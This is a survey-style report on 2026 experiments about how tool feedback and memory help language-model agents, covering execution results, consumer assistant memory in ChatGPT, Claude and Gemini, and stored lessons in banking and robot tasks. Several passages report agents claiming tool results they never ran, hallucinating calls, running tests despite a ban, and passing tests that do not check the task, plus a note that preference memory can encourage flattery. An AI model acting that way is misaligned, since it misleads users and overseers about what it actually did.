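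Several experiments from 2026 measure how much outside results add when the model stays the same. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Run, Read Back, Refine*, had a model write scripts for commercial chip-design software and varied only the results it got back from running them. Another team, He and colleagues, hid the results of running code from a model writing checkers. *SimuVerity* (2026) had a model build simulations of engineering systems in a program called Simulink, and took away its ability to run them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, barred two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, from running tests while fixing bugs in open-source Python projects. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, had a model small enough to run on a laptop write short Python functions, either in one attempt or with up to three rounds of error messages and repairs.

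| Experiment | Model | Without results | With results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.8% | 76.5% |
| He and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.3% | 39.7% |
| *SimuVerity* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.9 points | 78.5 points |
| Lin and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| McAndrews | Llama 3.2 3B | 46.7% | 57.3% |

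The gains range from half a point to about 70 points, and the largest are the least reliable. *SimuVerity* used only ten tasks, chosen because the model had done well on them with all its tools, so its score would probably have fallen somewhat on a second try anyway. He and colleagues compared a new run with an older one made under different conditions, and they warn that the missing feedback may not explain the whole gap. The model was about equally active with and without the results, though, making between 72 and 73 tool calls per task in both runs.

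Liu and colleagues tested how much feedback helps a model on 449 tasks, with five runs of each condition. A model that had documentation but couldn't run anything solved 68.6% of the tasks. When it could run its scripts but got nothing back, it solved 68.8%, so running them barely helped without the results. A pass-or-fail verdict raised the share to 71.9%, and the full output, with error messages and the state of the design, raised it to 76.5%. With only the verdict, the model averaged 43 tool calls per task, compared with 26 when it saw the full output, because it had to guess where the fault was.

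On the 158 tasks for one of the programs, Liu and colleagues also limited how often the model could run its code. The model solved 64% with one run, 69% with three, 78% with ten and 82.5% with no limit. When each run returned the state left by the previous run instead of the current one, the model solved 73%, which was better than with three runs but much worse than with unlimited runs that returned the current state.

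The strongest evidence against a large benefit comes from Lin and colleagues. Over 400 pairs of attempts by the two commercial agents, running tests turned 21 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, a net gain of five that is well within chance. Despite the ban, Claude Code still launched a test about 0.8 times per bug, often without getting a usable result. When the researchers blocked test commands outright on 100 of the bugs, Claude Code fixed 63, compared with 67 when it could run tests. The samples are too small to rule out a gain of a few points, but the results make a gain as large as the one in *CheckerBench* very unlikely for these bugs.

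Claude Code and Codex often had little to learn from tests. In 54–66% of cases, they edited the code only once, whether or not they could run it. When they failed both with and without tests, the tests they had chosen usually didn't reveal the problem. Among such failures where the agent had checked its patch, at least one of its own tests had passed in 81% of Claude Code's cases and in all of Codex's. Those tests did pass, but they didn't check what the task required.

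The kind of software probably explains much of the disagreement, because tool results help most when they supply information the model could not have read or remembered. A bug in a popular Python project comes with a written description and readable source code, and the model may have seen the project in training. Chip-design software is closed and poorly documented, and whether a script works depends on what the design contains when it runs.

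### More information or more attempts?

The gain in McAndrews's experiment could come from repeated attempts rather than from feedback. The model with feedback got up to four attempts at each function, and the harness stopped at the first one that passed the benchmark's own tests. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, four attempts give it a 59% chance, even without error messages. Repeated attempts might also explain the results in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), in which four models all improved on 32 hard problems once they could read error messages and try again.

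*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) made the fairer comparison by letting small code models start afresh the same way, without seeing their failures. These blind attempts did better than repairs based on feedback, and the feedback harmed the smallest models' results. The copying that Kwon and colleagues measured may explain this. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) points out that almost every harness appends the failed action word for word before the error message, and examines why small models then repeat the failed call. It says the usual assumption, that reading an error helps a model avoid it, is well supported for capable models.

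McAndrews found that repairs fixed many undefined names and syntax errors, but seldom fixed code that ran and gave the wrong answer. In the open-rate script, the misspelt `bounce` is an error of the first type and the unexplained 0.088 is one of the second. The small model also tended to break working code if the harness kept prompting it for improvements after the tests had passed.

### Where the channel breaks

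Even a correct result can fail to help, either because too little of it reaches the context or because the model doesn't use it. (Tests can also be wrong, and Dong (2026), in *ExeCRE*, counted an average of 113 cases in which one self-correction method criticised code that was already correct.)

**Truncated results.** Harnesses shorten or delete old results to save space. In a small test in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), an agent ran into the same error again in all nine cases when the harness had hidden the earlier error message, and in none of nine when it had kept it. Sometimes the tool itself leaves out the useful part. In the chip-design experiment, 89% of one program's error logs gave a line number, compared with 0.2% of those from Cadence Virtuoso, which uses a scripting language called SKILL. SKILL attempts that ran out of time had typically run code 23 times, compared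 with four times for successful ones.

Too much tool output can also hurt a model's performance. Lin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model with a context of about 65,000 tokens. When encouraged to run only one test per bug, the model produced a patch for 74 of 100 bugs in one set. When it could run unlimited tests, their output crowded its context and it produced patches for only 50.

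**Ignored results.** A result may be in the context without affecting what the model does. *RobotWorld* therefore distinguishes receiving an observation from changing an action because of it. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, counts feedback as used only if a later action is based on it. Issuing a different command next is not enough, since the model might have done so anyway.

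*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 cases in which agents in a text game of household tasks neglected a new observation. The agents held no strong belief about the relevant fact before acting. Right after acting, they held a strong but wrong belief, and kept it despite the observation that contradicted it. This looks like the delusion described earlier, with the agent treating its own action as evidence that the action had worked.

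*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested whether models notice a wrong tool result. After the model wrote its first request, the test harness secretly changed one input, for instance from London to Manchester, and returned the result for the changed request. When the altered call ran without errors, two thirds of the answers that had been correct without the change became wrong. It was rare for a model to notice the problem and repeat the call. Most of the models tested were older, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

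**Claimed results.** A model can also report a result without having run the tool. Gurram found this in 0% to 42.5% of attempts, depending on the model, and the harness was largely responsible. It let a model write a request and a final answer together, filling in the result it expected, and accepted the answer without running the request. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of attempts in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for requests. Halting the model after each request, as in step 2 of the cycle above, prevents it from answering before the request runs. Invented calls and outputs still occur in other settings. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) found some hallucination in 9% of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4.

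A tool result describes the world at the moment the tool runs. The recipient of an email may answer it the next day, and the owner of a report may notice a wrong figure a month later. By then the task is over, and the last result the model read was a "sent" confirmation or a passing test. The model can learn of later effects only if someone reports them or a later check, such as a web search, finds them.

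**Lost results.** *MURPHY* (2025), which trains models to make better use of error messages, notes that the usual set-ups leave the model unchanged. The shop keeps the corrected script when the session closes, but unless the harness has stored the lesson from the error, the model starts the next script with no record of the misspelt name or the test that caught it.

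## Memory of past conversations in consumer assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry information from one conversation into the next. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) call this memory and build it in two main ways, both of which supply it as text in the assistant's context. In memory synthesis, a background process turns many conversations into notes about the user, and the harness places those notes in later contexts. In chat-history search, the harness keeps the old conversations and fetches passages from them when they seem relevant.

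### How each design works

Memory synthesis goes through these steps:

1. The user has a conversation, and the harness stores the transcript.
2. Some time later, a language model reads the new transcripts together with the existing notes.
3. It writes an updated version of the notes, which keeps a few facts and leaves out most of the conversation.
4. When the user starts a new conversation, the harness adds the notes to the context without anyone asking for them.

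An older version of Claude's memory follows these steps closely. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it summarises the user's chats, updates the summary every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project. (A project is a folder of related chats with its own separate memory.)

Chat-history search does most of its work later, when the user has a new question:

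1. The harness stores the transcript and divides it into passages that software can search.
2. In a later conversation, the user asks about something discussed before, or the model judges that an old chat would help.
3. The model writes a search request, in the same form as any other tool call.
4. The software ranks the stored passages by how closely they match the request and returns the best few.
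5. The model reads these passages and writes its reply.

The ranking usually compares meanings as well as words. A separate model turns the request into a list of numbers, q, and each passage into another, d. The software then calculates their similarity, commonly as (q · d)/(|q||d|), which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A search for "email titles" can therefore find a chat that mentioned only "subject lines".

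| | Memory synthesis | Chat-history search |
|---|---|---|
| What the harness stores | Short notes, mostly about the user | The conversations themselves |
| Who starts retrieval | The harness, automatically | The user, by asking, or the model, by requesting a search |
| What the model reads | The notes, without the exchange behind them | Passages in their original wording, which can include the model's own replies |
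| What the user can change | The text of the notes | Which chats are available: the user can delete one, or hold it in a mode that saves nothing |

A harness could avoid both designs by putting every old conversation into the context, but only until the window fills up. At 2,000 words a day, or about 2,700 tokens, a user's conversations with an assistant would fill a million-token window in about a year. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the million-token window of Google's Gemini 3 by orders of magnitude.

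The harness therefore has to select what the model reads, either through synthesis, which fixes what to keep before the next question is known, or through search, which runs after the question arrives but has to find the right passage.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a first test of memory that February, and a wider launch followed in April. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. ChatGPT kept these details in a list, and users could read the list and delete entries. OpenAI now calls these entries saved memories.

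OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's saved-memory system relied in practice on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and that saved memories tended to go out of date. An entry about the July trip could still be in the list in September, and ChatGPT might then recommend restaurants in the wrong country.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could refer to all of a user's past conversations. *Dreaming* identifies this feature as the first version of dreaming, OpenAI's name for a background process that curates memories from the chat history. The feature therefore worked mainly by synthesis, although the announcement made it sound like search. At first, dreaming only supplemented ChatGPT's saved memories because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work alone.

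In January 2026, ChatGPT became able to find specific details from past chats more reliably when asked, and to list any chat it used as a source, according to a release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*. For TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations*, a reporter tested this by asking ChatGPT what they had discussed a year earlier. ChatGPT gave a detailed breakdown, which included a series of questions about Nicolas Winding Refn's films that the reporter had forgotten. The test shows that the search can work, but one test is not enough to establish how often it does.

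In June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory system around dreaming. A prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel replaced the list of separate facts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. OpenAI had also cut the computing needed to serve free users by about 80%, which made it practical to offer them dreaming.

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how the feature works as of late October 2026. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. It searches the history only when that is likely to improve the answer. The user can correct the visible profile, mark a topic not to be mentioned again or, in some accounts, go back to the old list. The profile is only an overview and can leave out details that still influence replies.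 The list of sources under a reply may also be incomplete. To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete it from the profile, the saved memories and every chat, file or app that contains it.

### Claude

Anthropic introduced the two designs in the opposite order, starting with search. Dataconomy's *Anthropic gives Claude a real memory and lets users edit it directly* (2025) reports that in August 2025 users became able to refer to specific earlier chats. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams* announced the summary for business customers in September 2025 and extended it to individual subscribers in October.

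Claude's memory changed again on 25 August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Claude now writes short files on separate topics during a conversation instead of summarising it afterwards. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who mentions that a deadline has moved to September. Claude already has the new date in the next conversation. With the older summary, the change could take up to a day to appear unless the user asked for it directly. Some Enterprise customers still have the older version.

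Users can read, edit or delete each topic file, and a correction applies to every later conversation. Search remains a separate feature for paying users, and each search appears in the chat as a tool call.

Within three months, OpenAI moved ChatGPT from entries written during the chat to a profile written in the background, and Anthropic moved Claude the other way, from a background summary to notes written during the chat. Background synthesis can combine evidence from several conversations. If the shop owner complains about low open rates in three separate months, the process can read the complaints together and record a pattern. Notes written during a chat are available sooner, but the model bases them mainly on the current conversation.

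### Gemini

Google also began with retrieval. In February 2025, it announced that Gemini would use relevant past chats when paying subscribers asked about something they had already discussed (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). In August 2025, Google added a setting that lets Gemini learn details and preferences from past conversations over time. The setting is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. It reached free users outside Europe in February 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026).

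Personal Intelligence, a beta feature from January 2026, lets Gemini also use Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Google's search history if the user connects them. Google's *Personal Intelligence* explains that Gemini checks whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected apps could help with an answer, so the user doesn't have to ask for a search. Venkatachary writes that the model makes tool calls to retrieve specific details, and a technique called context packing then selects and condenses material to fit the context window. Gemini therefore condenses some material after it receives the question, when it is easier to tell which details matter.

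Users can add, edit and delete explicit instructions, such as a request for vegetarian recipes only, and they can delete old chats. They can also bring memories over from another company's assistant. *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) explains that users can ask the old assistant to summarize their preferences, then paste the summary into Gemini. They can also upload their whole chat history as a ZIP file. The summary alone would include details such as a sibling's name and the user's taste in food, but it would probably leave out the old assistant's advice and anything the user told it about the results.

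### The newsletter a month later

Suppose the shop owner asks for a subject line in March, and the model suggests "Spring treats inside!!!". She sends the newsletter, and 4% of recipients open it. In April she starts a new conversation to ask for the next subject line.

If she never told the assistant about the result, neither design can supply it. Search may return the March conversation with the exact subject line, but the open rate is in her mailing service account.

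If she typed "that one only got 4%" into the March chat before closing it, the result is in the store, and a single retrieved passage can contain both the subject line and its open rate. The model can then attribute the result to its own output. But something has to trigger the search, and if she asks for April's subject line without mentioning March, the model may not look for old newsletters.

A stored profile reaches the model without a trigger. It may record that a user owns a shop, sends a monthly newsletter and likes a cheerful tone. These details are useful, but they wouldn't stop the model from suggesting another line with three exclamation marks after one had failed. Anthropic's list of what Claude remembers covers the user's role, projects, preferences, working style, and the people and places in their life. OpenAI's sample profile covers work, hobbies, travel and community involvement.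 Neither list mentions the assistant's own advice or how it turned out, though a failed newsletter could be recorded as a detail of ongoing work.

A profile can still help if it includes her usual open rate of 9%, because the model can then identify 4% as a poor result when she reports it. If the notes also include a conclusion, such as that exclamation marks put her customers off, they would be a lesson memory.

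What Claude can find also depends on where she has the conversations. A search covers either all chats outside projects or the chats inside one project, and it can't find incognito chats. If the owner drafts newsletters in a project called "Marketing" and reports the 4% in an ordinary chat, no single search can return both the advice and its result.

The subject of a conversation can also keep a result out of memory. By default, Claude doesn't save topics related to health. If someone follows its suggestions for back pain and later reports that the pain got worse, Claude won't save this feedback to memory unless the user has changed the setting. A paying user could still ask Claude to search the old chat.

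Transcripts also have disadvantages. If models copy old subject lines as readily as Kwon and colleagues' models copied old programs, retrieving "Spring treats inside!!!" could make a model more likely to write a similar one. A note such as "plain subject lines have done better" avoids this, but omits the wording a later model would need to check the conclusion.

Search is also poorly suited to comparing many results. To learn which kind of line works, the model would need the lines and open rates from every month, but search returns only the passages closest to the request. If the shop's open rate averages 9% over a year, but the three newsletters retrieved had rates of 10%, 11% and 12%, the model would set its baseline at 11%. Venkatachary acknowledges a similar problem in Gemini, which may have information on only a fraction of a user's activities when asked to summarise the past month.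 A running table in the notes would solve the shop's problem if the owner reported every result.

An assistant with connected apps might discover a failure that the user never reported, though not through memory. If the mailing service emails the owner a monthly report, an assistant with access to her Gmail might find the 4% without her typing it. It would be checking an outside record rather than stored conversations, and something would have to prompt it to look, such as a question from her or a scheduled task.

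### Wrong updates and lost details

Notes need updating as the world changes, but the harness often has no direct evidence of the change. *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT revises "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip's dates have passed. This is usually right, but if the user cancelled without mentioning it, the revised note could record a trip that never happened. Likewise, a note that the owner "will send the newsletter on Tuesday" could become a note that she sent it, and the model might then try to assess the effect of an email that nobody received.

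Venkatachary lists several related errors among Gemini's known problems, without saying how often they occur:

- Gemini often treats the record of a transaction as proof of a completed action. It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day.
- It can miss a major change, such as a divorce, and suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner.
- It can attribute one person's taste to another. A receipt for heavy metal tickets may lead it to suggest more concerts, although the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother.
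- It can rely too heavily on one known interest, so that a fan of coffee shops who asks for a trip to Australia gets an itinerary full of them.
- It sometimes overlooks corrections. A user says that they don't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse again.

The steakhouse case is the most relevant because the user gave feedback on a suggestion and the next suggestion didn't reflect it. The harness may not have stored the correction, the search may not have returned it, or the model may have read it and recommended the steakhouse anyway. Venkatachary says this often happens with ambiguous prompts, and "I don't usually eat steak" does allow for exceptions.

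In the book case, the confirmation email only acknowledges the purchase, like a mail tool's "sent" message. The later return of the book is evidence about whether the purchase was a good one. A recommendation system that records the purchase but not the return would count a failure as a success.

Condensing a conversation also separates conclusions from their evidence. Claude's older system removed a deleted conversation's contents from the summary within a day. The present system keeps topic files after the user deletes the chat that produced them, and the user has to delete them separately. ChatGPT treats saved memories the same way. For example, a note that customers dislike exclamation marks might be based on one newsletter sent in a holiday week. If the user deletes the chat containing the only record of that evidence, the note remains, but a later model could not find out what it was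 based on.

### What the companies measure

*Dreaming* sets out three aims for memory: ChatGPT should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. OpenAI tested each aim separately.

In the first test, the model gets a prompt that it can answer well only by recalling facts about the user. In OpenAI's example, the user asks what to buy so that the flash on "my underwater photography setup" works automatically, and a good answer depends on the camera, housing and flash units mentioned in earlier chats. The model scores if it uses these facts correctly. In the second test, a user who has said that they are vegetarian might ask for meal prep ideas, which should all be vegetarian. The third test uses questions whose right answer has changed over time, such as a request for takeaway food after the user has come home from Singapore.

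Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the scores for the last two versions:

| OpenAI's test | 2025: saved memories and early dreaming | 2026: rebuilt dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The 2024 system, which used only saved memories, scored 41.5% on recall and 31.4% on preferences, according to The Decoder. From 2025 to 2026, the failure rate fell by nearly half for recall and for staying current, and by about a third for preferences. These are large gains, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and published the results to promote the product. If the model that wrote the replies also improved between versions, some of the gain came from the model rather than its memory. The 2026 system still failed on roughly one recall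 prompt in six and one time-sensitive prompt in four.

The recall score is also for single prompts, but to learn from the newsletter the model needs the March subject line, its 4% open rate and the usual 9% together. If each were recalled 82.8% of the time, independently of the others, the model would have all three in only 57% of cases (0.828³). The facts wouldn't be independent, though. Search tends to return or miss them together if they are in the same chat, which makes it more likely that the model gets all three. A process that decides about each fact separately could easily keep the usual open rate and drop the subject line.

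None of the three tests measures whether the assistant's earlier advice worked. In the photography example, the right answer depends on which camera the user owns, and it would be the same even if the last flash ChatGPT recommended had not fit. The older academic benchmarks LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, also consist mainly of questions about what long conversations contained.

A model can score well on these tests and still repeat a failure. It could recall that the owner runs a shop, keep to her cheerful tone and know that it is now April, yet write another line like the one that got 4%. The second aim, following her preferences, could even make this more likely. If she has said that she loves exclamation marks, a test of preference-following would reward the model for using them, even though the open rates suggest that her customers feel differently. (Remembering what users like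 can encourage flattery for a similar reason.) The best reply might remind her that the last line with exclamation marks did badly and leave the choice to her, but the model would need to know the result as well as the preference.

Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published a test of this kind for its consumer assistant. Before extending memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, Anthropic tested whether the feature could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help people get around its safeguards. It adjusted the feature after finding responses that needed work. These safety tests didn't measure whether Claude's advice improved.

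The closest thing to a test of learning from results is for a different product, Anthropic's memory for developers' agents. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that the company optimises this memory against internal benchmarks for long-running agents that "improve across sessions". But an agent could improve for many reasons, including a better record of where files are, so a rising score would not show that it had learned which of its earlier actions failed.

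This would be easy to test directly with two chat histories, identical except that the owner reports an open rate of 4% in one and 14% in the other, against a usual rate of 9%. The tester then starts a new conversation and asks for the next subject line. An assistant that learns from outcomes should move away from the old line after the 4% result and stay closer to it after the 14% result. One that only remembers the owner's preferences would write much the same line both times. Repeating the test with the result in the notes, in a retrieved transcript, and directly in the prompt would also show whether a failure came from the memory system or the model.

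## Lessons stored after an outcome is known

Consumer assistants mostly store facts about their users. Researchers who build agents have also tested storing lessons, which are short rules a model saves after one task for use in later ones.

### From one attempt to the next

A lesson memory works in a cycle:

1. The model attempts a task, and the harness keeps a record of the attempt.
2. The outcome arrives. An outcome verdict gives only success or failure, while a correction gives the right action.
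3. The harness shows the model the record and the outcome and asks what it should do next time. Researchers call this step reflection.
4. The model writes a rule, and the harness stores it.
5. In a later task, the harness or the model searches the store, and the rules that match enter the context.
6. The model attempts the new task with these rules in view, and the result starts the next round.

Suppose the mailing service sent the shop's open rates to a harness like this. In March, the model would see that "Spring treats inside!!!" had a 4% open rate, compared with the usual 9%, and might write "When writing the newsletter's subject line, do not use exclamation marks." In April, it would find this rule before writing the next subject line. The harness would keep the lesson for later use, which plain chat does not do. The model decides what caused a result when it reflects on it, and here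 its explanation would be a guess, because one poor month can have other causes.

In 2023, Shinn and colleagues built Reflexion, an agent that turned feedback on a failed attempt into written advice for its next try. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues introduced ExpeL, which drew reusable lessons from successes and failures during a training phase. ReasoningBank, from Ouyang and colleagues in 2025, stores general strategies and retrieves those from the earlier tasks most similar to the current one. Its lessons depend on a language model's judgment of whether each attempt succeeded. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem asked whether a model could instead learn from feedback that a working service already produces, such as whether the customer accepted the solution.

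### Four tries at 97 banking tasks

The agent answers customers of a simulated bank in a benchmark called τ-bench. Another language model plays the customer and follows a goal that the agent can't see. The agent can search about 700 documents containing the bank's rules by keyword. After the conversation, a program compares the bank's database with the correct final state, and any mismatch counts as a failure.

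The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, and it finished the first round of all 97 before starting the second. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No memory.** The agent can search every policy document but keeps nothing between conversations.
- **Verdicts.** After each conversation, the agent learns only whether the final state was right, and writes a lesson.
- **Corrections.** After a failure, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions before it writes its lesson.

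The agent without memory can read the same documents, so any advantage the other two have must come from something other than access to the bank's rules.

The lessons have a fixed form that pairs a situation with an action to take or avoid. In an invented example, a customer wants the card with the most cash back and no annual fee, and the agent orders card A when the right choice was card B. If the agent learns only that it was wrong, it may write "WHEN a customer wants the most cash back and no fee, do NOT order card A", and its instructions forbid it to guess the right card. If it also receives the correct answer, it writes "THEN order card B". After a success, it records the action that worked. The harness accepts lessons only after the conversation has ended, so the agent can't store a confident mistake halfway through.

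A verdict carries little information when failure is the usual result. Mistral Large, an open model, solved only 6.4% of the attempts without memory. At that rate, learning whether an attempt succeeded is worth on average about a third of a bit, and a failure rules out one course of action among many. Even so, verdicts helped:

| Tasks solved by Mistral Large, out of 97 | No memory | Verdicts | Corrections |
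|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Second trial | 7 | 8 | 18 |
| Third trial | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Fourth trial | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Share of all 388 attempts | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |

The three conditions began at about the same level, which suggests that the extra tools and instructions in the memory conditions did little by themselves. The gains appeared only after the store held lessons from earlier trials of the same tasks. For verdicts, the 95% interval on the gain is 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small. For corrections, it is 5.7 to 15.7 points.

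Corrections also helped a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5. It succeeded in 24.8% of its attempts without memory and 39.7% with corrections. With corrections, the number of tasks it solved rose from 26 in the first trial to 48 in the fourth. Tablan and colleagues did not test Sonnet with verdicts alone, to save money.

The difference between verdicts and corrections is clearest on the 84 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory. It solved 22 of them at least once with corrections, but only five with verdicts. A verdict can steer the model away from a failed action, but the model still has to find the right one.

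With corrections, Mistral still failed 65 of the 97 tasks on all four attempts, although it had received the correct actions three times before the last attempt. The agent had to search its memory, recognise the situation from what the customer said, and carry out every step. Even with the relevant documents in the prompt, the best models score only about 40% on these tasks.

### Keeping a solution

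Tablan and colleagues use the hold rate to measure how often a model that solves a task in one trial solves it again in the next. Mistral's hold rate was 88% with verdicts (23 of 26 cases) and 65% with corrections (28 of 43).

An agent with no memory can still have a high hold rate, because some tasks are easier than others. If it always solved the same two tasks out of ten and no others, it would succeed 20% of the time and repeat every success. Mistral's hold rate was 65% with corrections and 61% without memory, which is not clear evidence of retention. The evidence is stronger for Sonnet, whose hold rate was 83% with corrections and 70% without memory.

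The figure for corrections may be lower because they also led to successes on tasks that the model could barely do even when given the answer. Verdicts mainly help a model keep solutions that it found by itself, probably on easier tasks.

On the benchmark's strictest score, which counts only tasks solved in all four trials, Mistral's three conditions were exactly equal at 3.1%, or three tasks each. To count, a task has to succeed on the first trial, before the agent has any lesson about it. The benchmark's formula gives a task with c successes in four trials a score of C(c, k)/C(4, k), the chance that k trials picked at random from the four all succeeded. A task that the agent fails once, learns from and then solves three times in a row scores as follows:

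- k = 1: 3/4
- k = 2: 3/6 = 1/2
- k = 3: 1/4
- k = 4: 0

At k = 4, it scores the same as a task the agent never solved. So the lead of corrections over no memory shrank from 10.6 points at k = 1 to 5.3 at k = 2, 2.3 at k = 3 and zero at k = 4. With Sonnet, corrections still scored higher than no memory at k = 4 (16.5% against 11.5%), perhaps because memory also helps a model repeat a success from the first trial.

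### Learning or storing answers?

Tablan and colleagues raise the objection that the agent could simply be looking up answers, since it meets every task four times. They reply that the agent never stores the customer's hidden goal, only a rule tied to behaviour it could observe, and that the simulated customer words things differently each time, so the agent has to recognise that a rule applies. They also found that each model benefited from reading the other's store, which they take as a sign that the rules contain knowledge about the tasks and not just one model's habits.

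The first reply shows that using the store takes some judgement, but after a failure the store contains the answer, because the agent must copy the correct actions into its rule word for word and the harness rejects a rule that leaves out a decisive value. The second reply is weaker, because another model could read a stored answer as easily as a general principle.

The first trials also suggest that the lessons did not generalize much. By the last tasks of the first round, the agent's store already held lessons from most of the others, and general lessons should have helped with tasks it had not seen. Yet first-trial success was only slightly higher with corrections than without memory, at 9 tasks against 6 for Mistral and 26 against 22 for Sonnet. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence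 that a model can learn to handle recurring situations, such as many customer requests, but it gives almost no evidence about new ones.

The experiment also differs from real work because the program that judged the outcomes never made a mistake, while verdicts in a real service can be late, wrong or missing. Each condition ran only once, so the intervals leave out some of the variation between runs. All three authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, although they have released the data and the test harness for others to check.

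The transfer between models was nevertheless large. For this test, Tablan and colleagues froze each store after its corrections run. Mistral's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read the store that Sonnet had built. Mistral had averaged 17.0% while building its own store, but the fairer comparison is with the 23.7% it reached on its fourth trial, when that store was nearly complete. Sonnet rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's store. It gained less mainly because Mistral had solved only seven tasks that Sonnet could not, compared with 49 that only Sonnet had solved. On these tasks, each model succeeded in about 31% of its attempts when using the other's store.

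An experiment with simulated robots gives better evidence of whether lessons help in new situations, because it tested them on scenes not used in training. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control robot arms by reading camera images and choosing where each hand should go. After every training episode, the model rewrote its notes, which were limited to 32 kilobytes. The researchers then froze the notes and tested the model on 510 new scenes. It succeeded in 81.7% of them, compared with 46.7% without the notes. In both cases, it could read a description of the task's stages, written from one demonstration.

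Some of the notes contained coordinates, so Yao and colleagues could measure how often the model reused them. On tasks where the objects always had the same layout, a typical successful run placed 76% of its arm movements within a centimetre of a stored position, compared with 3% for runs without the notes. On new layouts, the figure was 11%. But across 15 tasks, the model succeeded in 87.5% of scenes with new layouts and 83.1% of those with familiar ones. So the notes gave the model positions to reuse when a scene repeated, and when it didn't, they still gave useful advice, such as not trusting a single camera view to show that a peg is lined up with its hole.

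The notes also helped weaker models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 23.8% to 53.8% on a set of 130 test scenes when it read GPT-6 Astra's notes, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rose from 0.8% to 13.1%. DeepSeek often closed the robot's hand only to the width of the object, which doesn't grip it. GPT-6 Astra almost always closed the hand fully but never wrote this habit down, perhaps because it had no trouble with it, so DeepSeek couldn't learn it from the notes.

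### What the outcome adds to a record of the attempt

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the model needs to know the official outcome. On eight tasks, the model worked through 20 scenes and rewrote its notes after each one. It did this once with the official success result and score for each episode, and once without them. Both times, it could review its own commands and the camera images that followed.

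| Task | Success without outcomes | Success with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting coffee beans | 35% | 50% |
| Installing a gear | 25% | 65% |
| Inserting a peg | 90% | 65% |
| Tightening a nut | 60% | 30% |
| Loading a dishwasher | 95% | 90% |
| Placing utensils in a holder | 45% | 95% |
| Handling fruit | 70% | 95% |
| Placing a dish | 100% | 100% |
| Mean | 65.0% | 73.8% |

Withholding the outcomes lowered success on four tasks, raised it on three and made no difference on one. Success averaged 8.8 points higher with outcomes, but the effects varied so much between tasks that the standard error is about 10 points. Each task was run only once per condition, on 20 scenes, so the results are compatible with outcomes helping a good deal or not at all.

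On the last five scenes of the four tasks with varying layouts, the model succeeded 35% of the time without notes, 80% with notes written without an official verdict on the outcome, and 95% with notes written with one. Keeping notes, even without the verdict, therefore accounted for three quarters of the improvement.

The camera explains much of this. It lets the model see when a peg ends up in its hole, so the record already contains an observation of the effect, and a verdict adds little. The model may also have inferred success from being cut off early, because this benchmark stops an episode when the evaluator registers success.

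The banking agent, by contrast, cannot tell from its record whether it ordered the right card. The record shows that it ordered card A and that the customer said thank you, and both would look the same if card A were the wrong card. Only the comparison with the correct database reveals the mistake. The robot's images show the changed state and nearly show whether the robot achieved its purpose, while the bank's tools mostly confirm that an action ran. The newsletter is like the bank in this respect.

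An outcome can also mislead a model about why it succeeded. In four of its seven training successes on a robot task that involved putting a pen in a holder, the model received the official success signal while adjusting a pen that already seemed to be standing in the holder. The model wrote in its notes that a late adjustment "can precede success without proving its exact mechanism", but it recommended such adjustments anyway. With these notes, it succeeded in only 5 of 20 test scenes.

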